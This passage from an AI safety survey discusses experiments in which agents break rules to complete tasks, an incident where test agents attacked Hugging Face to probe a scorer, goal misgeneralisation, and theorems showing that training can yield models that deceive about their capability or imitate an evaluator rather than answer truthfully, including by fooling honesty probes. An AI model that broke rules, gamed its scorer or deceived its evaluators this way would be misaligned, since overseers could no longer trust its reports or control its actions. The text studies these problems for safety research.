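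Comparing F with G shows that usefulness affects whether agents take a permitted shortcut. No variant makes the shortcut both forbidden and useless, so the results don't show how much usefulness contributes to breaking rules. The best control for H would block the official route and make the forbidden shortcut useless. If agents still took it often, some of the 37 cases in H might reflect a habit of trying whatever commands remain when the official ones fail.

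The agents' messages suggest that most of them took the shortcut to complete the task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues had three language models review the 86 cases, and the review confirmed a task-directed shortcut in 83. The other three seem to be scoring errors. In 78 of the 83, the agent's messages linked the shortcut to its task, and in 74 the agent had tried the official route first. No human has validated the review, and an agent's explanation may not describe the real cause of its action.

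The results also depend heavily on a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut. A Claude model and a Gemini model had been the most goal-directed in the 2025 block tasks, so there is no simple link between goal-directedness in one generation of a developer's models and rule-breaking in the next.

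A small follow-up repeated H with the two Gemini models on the three tasks where shortcuts were most common. With no changes, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck, which counted as completing the task, reduced this to 4 of 18. This removes much of the incentive, since an agent no longer needs the shortcut to succeed. But a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules also reduced the number to 4 of 18, as did stating the specific rule in the prompt, although neither made the shortcut less useful for the task. With so few runs, the true effects of the three methods could differ considerably.

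In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The incident was not a controlled experiment, and nobody varied whether that knowledge would be useful.

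## 2024 to 2026: why good behaviour in training does not fix a model's goal or its honesty

Incentive theory assumes that an agent maximises the utility in its designers' diagram. Everitt and colleagues, for instance, define a response incentive by what every optimal policy does, where "optimal" means maximising the utility node, which represents the training score. The diagram therefore shows what would raise that score. If training produces a system that pursues something else, the system may act differently, and this is the most serious objection to applying the theory to trained models.

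The experiments behind the objection date from the early 2020s. In 2025 and 2026, researchers turned the objection into theorems with worked examples but did not test the theorems on trained models.

### Reward and the goal a model learns

The alignment researcher Alex Turner made the objection in a 2022 essay, "Reward is not the optimization target". In reinforcement learning, the reward determines which computations in a network the training algorithm strengthens, but the network need not represent reward or want it. In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward an agent whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The computations that led to the act were probably about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those. An agent that never tried to seize the button in training was never rewarded for doing so, and it may have no tendency to seize it, even if an optimal policy would.

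Experiments showed that a network can competently pursue a goal other than the one its developers rewarded, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The best-known example is the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level even when the coin was elsewhere. Lauro Langosco and colleagues studied that agent and also trained another to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it did not need.

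Rohin Shah and colleagues described a similar case in a language model in 2022. They prompted Gopher, a DeepMind model, with example dialogues in which it asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When an expression contained no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question, such as what 6 was. Gopher learned this habit from the prompt, not from a reward, so the case illustrates the problem but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning.

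Incentive theory can partly answer this objection, because incentives still show which behaviours training reinforces. In the invented recommender example, polarising posts earned 1.2 clicks and neutral posts 1.0. A training process that tries both will strengthen the tendency to show polarising posts, whether the network learns to pursue clicks, angry users or no goal at all. The MONA experiments support this reply, because removing the reward for easy tests changed the model's behaviour without anyone having to know its goal.

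The reply holds only for behaviour the agent tries during training, and it gives little guidance about new conditions. In CoinRun, running to the right and getting the coin earned the same reward throughout training. A diagram of that training shows an incentive to get the coin, but the reward also reinforced running to the right.

### Carey's assessment of incentive theory

In the last chapter of his 2024 thesis, Carey judged that his research had succeeded in its first aim, which was to describe safety problems more precisely. His main example was Farquhar and colleagues' work on path-specific objectives, which brought worries about users' preferences and about training data under one concept. He also thought that the conditions for safe shutdown could become a reference point for judging past and future proposals, but noted that the work's impact was yet to be seen.

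He called the theory's use in designing safe systems a partial success. The applications he could cite were the recommender simulation, the behavioural test of intention on language models, and some proposals for measuring manipulation and auditing systems.

Part of the difficulty is practical. To stop a recommender from manipulating its users' preferences, its designers need to know either how the recommender represents that manipulation or how the preferences would develop naturally. The representation is hard to extract from a network, and data on how preferences develop naturally may be expensive. The redesigned system may also perform worse than the original.

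The graphical criteria also do not measure an incentive's strength, and computing that strength requires answering counterfactual questions that sometimes no data can settle. Carey suggests either adding independence assumptions or replacing the definitions with ones that are easier to test. He also advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts and then looking for uses. For example, if the problem is to get a system to explain its decisions, response incentives could help identify what influences an optimal decision, but whether the system can explain itself has little to do with incentives.

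All these limits apply even if the trained system pursues exactly the utility in the diagram. Carey's chapter does not discuss the possibility that it pursues something else.

### Predicting an agent from its past behaviour

Suppose that developers have watched an agent make many decisions in one environment and want to know what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much they can conclude. They assume that the agent has a causal model of the world and chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to that model. They also assume that the developers can observe the utility, which lies between 0 and 1, and that the agent is "grounded". This means that its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision d in the training environment:

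P̂_d(v) = P_d(v)

where P_d gives the true probabilities of all the variables after decision d, and P̂_d gives the agent's. These assumptions are generous, since the agent has the intended goal, optimises perfectly and makes no mistakes about its training environment. Its behaviour after a shift can still be impossible to predict.

In the paper's example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. The table gives the share of patients with each combination of blood pressure and outcome.

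| Blood pressure and outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| High, patient recovers | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High, patient does not recover | 0.2 | 0 |
| Not high, patient recovers | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not high, patient does not recover | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Treatment 1 is better in this environment, with a recovery rate of 0.6 against 0.4. Now suppose that the system will treat patients who also take a second drug, which fixes everyone's blood pressure at the high level. The 40% who would have had high blood pressure anyway respond as before. The data do not show how the other 60% will respond, because some hidden factor may affect both a patient's blood pressure and their response to treatment. Recovery under treatment 1 could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 1.0, and under treatment 0 anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The advantage of treatment 1 lies somewhere between

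0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4 and 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8

Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that both reproduce the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 cures 80% of the patients on the second drug and treatment 0 cures 20%. In the other, treatment 1 cures 40% of them and treatment 0 cures 80%. A system that had learned the first model would choose treatment 1, and one that had learned the second would choose treatment 0. Nothing either system does in the original environment reveals which model it has.

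Their first theorem gives the exact condition under which developers can rule a decision out. After an intervention that sets Z to z, they can be sure that the agent will not choose d* if some other decision d does better even when the unknown cases go as badly as possible for d and as well as possible for d*. For an agent that observes nothing about the individual case, and a utility Y of 0 or 1, the condition is

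P_d(Y = 1, Z = z) > P_d*(Y = 1, Z = z) + 1 − P_d*(Z = z)

In the example, this requires 0.4 > 0.2 + 0.6, which is false. Suppose instead that a share p of the original patients had high blood pressure, and that treatment 1 still cured all of them while treatment 0 cured half. The condition is then p > p/2 + (1 − p), which holds when p is above two thirds. Developers can therefore predict an agent better when the new condition was already common in training.

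Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the range, provided that the agent is grounded in each of them. Knowing more about the causal structure can also help, for example that a measured variable accounts for the link between blood pressure and recovery. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, no decision can be ruled out, whatever the training data. Some information about the new environment makes this result less extreme. For example, if 90% of a new group of patients have high blood pressure, treatment 1's advantage for those patients is at least −0.55, which is still too low to exclude either treatment.

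These limits come from the agent's unknown causal model, but the same method can allow for an unknown goal. Suppose that the medical system has learned to pursue its own measure of health, and that this measure indicates health at least 90% of the time when the real one does. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1, as the system sees it, falls from −0.4 to

0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64

If the two measures have no known connection, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the training data give no information about what the system will do. The developers have to justify the figure of 90% in training, which is the hard part for a language model, but they don't have to know how the two measures relate after the shift.

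Behaviour reveals even less about whether a system believes its decisions are fair. Under the counterfactual definition, fairness depends on how a person's outcome would have changed had they belonged to a different group. If the average outcome is 0.6, the system may believe that this change would be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. The range always includes zero, so no behaviour can show that a system believes it is being unfair. Behaviour reveals slightly more about beliefs about harm, because it can set an upper limit. For example, a system may believe that treatment 1 harms at most 40% of patients, who would have recovered only with treatment 0.

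The 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt has a more hopeful conclusion because it assumes an observer who sees what the agent does after a huge range of shifts. Developers who have seen a model only in training and a few tests are closer to the situation Bellot and colleagues describe.

### An agent that mistakes one test for another

An agent can also pursue the expected goal but act unexpectedly because it is wrong about its situation. Diagrams with several agents usually assume that every agent knows the true diagram, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops this assumption. In its incomplete-information diagrams, each agent has its own diagram of the situation and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams and beliefs.

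In their example, a person tests an AI system before deploying it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise, and it can report either level. It gains 1 if the person deploys it and loses 1 if not. The person wants to know whether the system is honest and can see its true capability. They gain 1 from deploying a system that reported accurately and lose 5 from deploying one that did not. The person does best to deploy the system only if its report is accurate, so the system does best to tell the truth.

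The system, however, believes that it is taking a test for dangerous capabilities. In its diagram, the person sees only the report, gains 1 from deploying a weak system and loses 5 from deploying a strong one. If the system always reports low capability, deploying it is worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

to this imagined person, who therefore deploys it. So the system always reports low capability. When its capability is in fact high, the real person notices the false report and refuses to deploy it. A designer who analysed only the true diagram would have concluded that the system had no reason to hide anything.

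Foxabbott and colleagues prove that such games have a Nash equilibrium under mild conditions, but they argue that the equilibrium is a poor guide to behaviour because it may require an agent to expect random behaviour from another agent it has every reason to consider rational. They propose limiting the depth of the beliefs instead. At the lowest level, an agent treats everyone else's policy as fixed and chooses its best response, and the calculation then moves up one level at a time. The paper does not test language models, but they could face the situation it describes, since a model often has to infer from its prompt whether it is in a test and what the test is for.

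### Truthful answers and honest answers

If developers cannot tell from a system's behaviour what it believes, they might ask it. They would need to know that it answers honestly, even when they cannot check the answer. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, where "latent" describes facts that the people asking cannot observe. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, express the problem in causal influence diagrams.

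They use a true diagram of the environment, M*, and a subjective diagram, M^A, which represents the agent's beliefs. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is truthful if Y = y in the true diagram. It is honest if no other value is more probable according to the subjective diagram, given what the agent observes:

P_A(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_A(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible value ŷ

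In one example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, the referee lacks the correct information and repeats their call, which is honest but not truthful. Another referee has linesmen who are always right but believes they have taken bribes, so this referee's subjective diagram has no arrow from the player's position to the linesmen's report. This referee has the correct information but cannot use it. The referee ignores the report and gets the call wrong, which is again honest but not truthful.

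An honest answer in this sense is only a best guess. A model that gives a program a 51% chance of being correct is honest if it answers "correct", even though that answer leaves out the uncertainty. Dishonesty is also broader than deception as Ward and colleagues defined it in 2023, because an answer can be dishonest without being intended to give anyone a false belief.

Theorem 4.1 shows that if an agent is in a position to guess Y correctly, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always right, and the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. An agent is in this position when its observations always make one value of Y the most probable and that value is almost certainly the true one. Friedl and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to the observations determining Y with probability 1.

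The proof uses the 2024 theorem on robust agents and makes the same assumptions, including an unmediated task. By that theorem, an agent whose regret is at most δ has a causal model whose errors are at most proportional to δ. The true value of Y has a probability of 1 in the true diagram, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − cδ for some constant c. If cδ is below one half, the true value is the most probable one in the agent's model. If c were 5, an agent with a regret of 0.05 would give the true value a probability of at least 0.75.

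This step assumes that the agent believes the causal model an observer could calculate from its policies. The theorem is therefore most convincing for systems that use such a model to choose their answers.

Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the agent cannot always know the truth. A referee who earns a bonus for every correct call does best by making the call that seems most likely to be correct. So developers who can check a model's answers have good reason to reward the true ones. But this only shows that honesty is rewarded in training. Theorem 4.1 relies on a result that assumes the utility function is known, so it doesn't establish what goal the model has learned.

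### Two goals that earn the same reward

Lemma 1 states the general problem. A training environment is ambiguous between two utility functions, U and Ũ, if both have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. The two diverge substantially if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores very badly on U. Suppose developers train for U in an environment that is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and training may output any agent that is optimal for U in training. Then training may output an agent that competently pursues Ũ under new distributions.

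The proof uses an agent that maximises Ũ under every distribution. Its policies are optimal for Ũ under the training distributions, and because of the ambiguity they are also optimal for U, so training may produce this agent. Under the distribution where the two functions diverge, the agent still maximises Ũ and so does very badly by U. In CoinRun, U could be reaching the coin and Ũ reaching the end of the level.

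Friedl and colleagues apply the lemma to a model whose answers are checked by an evaluator, either a person or a program. In the diagram, the utility depends on the model's answer and the evaluator's verdict, so the truth affects the utility only through the verdict. An "evaluation simulator" is a model that gives the answer the evaluator would consider correct.

One of their examples is a model that labels code snippets as correct or faulty, with a human engineer as the evaluator. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the engineer judges all 1,000 training snippets correctly but gets 40 out of 100 harder ones wrong. One model has learned to report whether the code is correct, and another to report what the engineer would think. Assume the first always knows the right answer and the second always predicts the engineer's answer.

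| Model | Engineer's score on 1,000 training snippets | Engineer's score on 100 hard snippets | True answers on 100 hard snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |
| Imitates the engineer | 1,000 | 100 | 60 |

The two models give the same answers throughout training, so no score based on those answers can separate them. Testing them on the hard snippets with the same engineer is worse, because the imitator gets the higher score.

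Theorem 5.2 generalises this case. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training distributions but makes some under another distribution. If training does not distinguish between agents that are equally capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof applies Lemma 1, with U rewarding the most probable true answer and Ũ rewarding agreement with the evaluator's verdict.

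If the evaluator also makes mistakes during training, training can favour a dishonest model. Mistakes are learnable when the model's observations make one answer most likely to be true and a different one most likely to win the evaluator's approval. Theorem 5.1 shows that every agent that is optimal for the training score is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. If the developers added the 100 hard snippets to the training data with the engineer's labels, the imitator would score 1,100 and the honest model 1,060.

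Random mistakes do not have this effect. If the engineer mislabels one snippet in ten at random, the true answer still earns the reward nine times out of ten. But if the engineer overlooks a certain type of bug seven times out of ten, a model that recognises the bug earns the reward more often by calling the code correct.

Designers could anticipate this second problem from a diagram of the training set-up, since the model's utility depends on the engineer's verdict, not directly on the code. The diagram helps less when the engineer makes no mistakes in training, because honesty and imitation are then both optimal.

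### When training is not indifferent

Friedl and colleagues state in their abstract that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. Theorem 5.2 adds the condition that training is indifferent between equally capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may output either. Training that always produced honest models would therefore still count as indifferent if nobody had reason to expect this. The theorem also gives no probabilities, so it would hold even if only one training run in a thousand produced an imitator.

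A known bias in the learning process would break the condition. Training algorithms do not choose at random among the networks that fit the data, and they may favour solutions that are simpler or closer to what the network has already learned. In the code example, such a bias could favour either honesty or imitation. An imitator that can find every bug also has to predict which ones the engineer will miss, and this extra step might make honesty easier to learn. But an imitator needs no more skill than the engineer, since it never has to find the bugs the engineer overlooks. Next-token training has also given language models long practice at predicting what people will write. Only experiments can determine which tendency is stronger.

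Developers can run such an experiment by planting subtle bugs in working code, so that they know the right answers even where the engineer does not. In the invented example, the imitator is wrong on 40% of the hard snippets. If it were wrong equally often on planted bugs, its chance of getting all ten out of ten right would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Developers could also train on the planted bugs, which would remove the ambiguity for code of that kind. But if the model can tell planted bugs from naturally occurring ones, it could learn to be honest about the planted ones and still imitate the engineer on the rest. Lemma 1 then applies to any kind of code the developers could not check.

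Feedback on a model's internals could also break the condition. The honest model and the imitator give the same answers in training but may compute them differently, so training could reward the honest computation if researchers had a way to read the model's beliefs from its activations. Friedl and colleagues suggest this as future work. The method would face a version of the same problem, because the truth and the engineer's opinion coincide on all 1,000 easy snippets, and a probe trained on them might learn to detect either. If the probe's reading became part of the training score, the model might also learn to produce activations that the probe reads as honest while still giving the engineer's answers.

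Reading a model's belief about a variable also requires the model to have one. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, but acknowledge that this may fail for advanced systems. A language model might judge code by features that do not correspond to "correct" or "faulty", in which case it is unclear what an honest answer would be.
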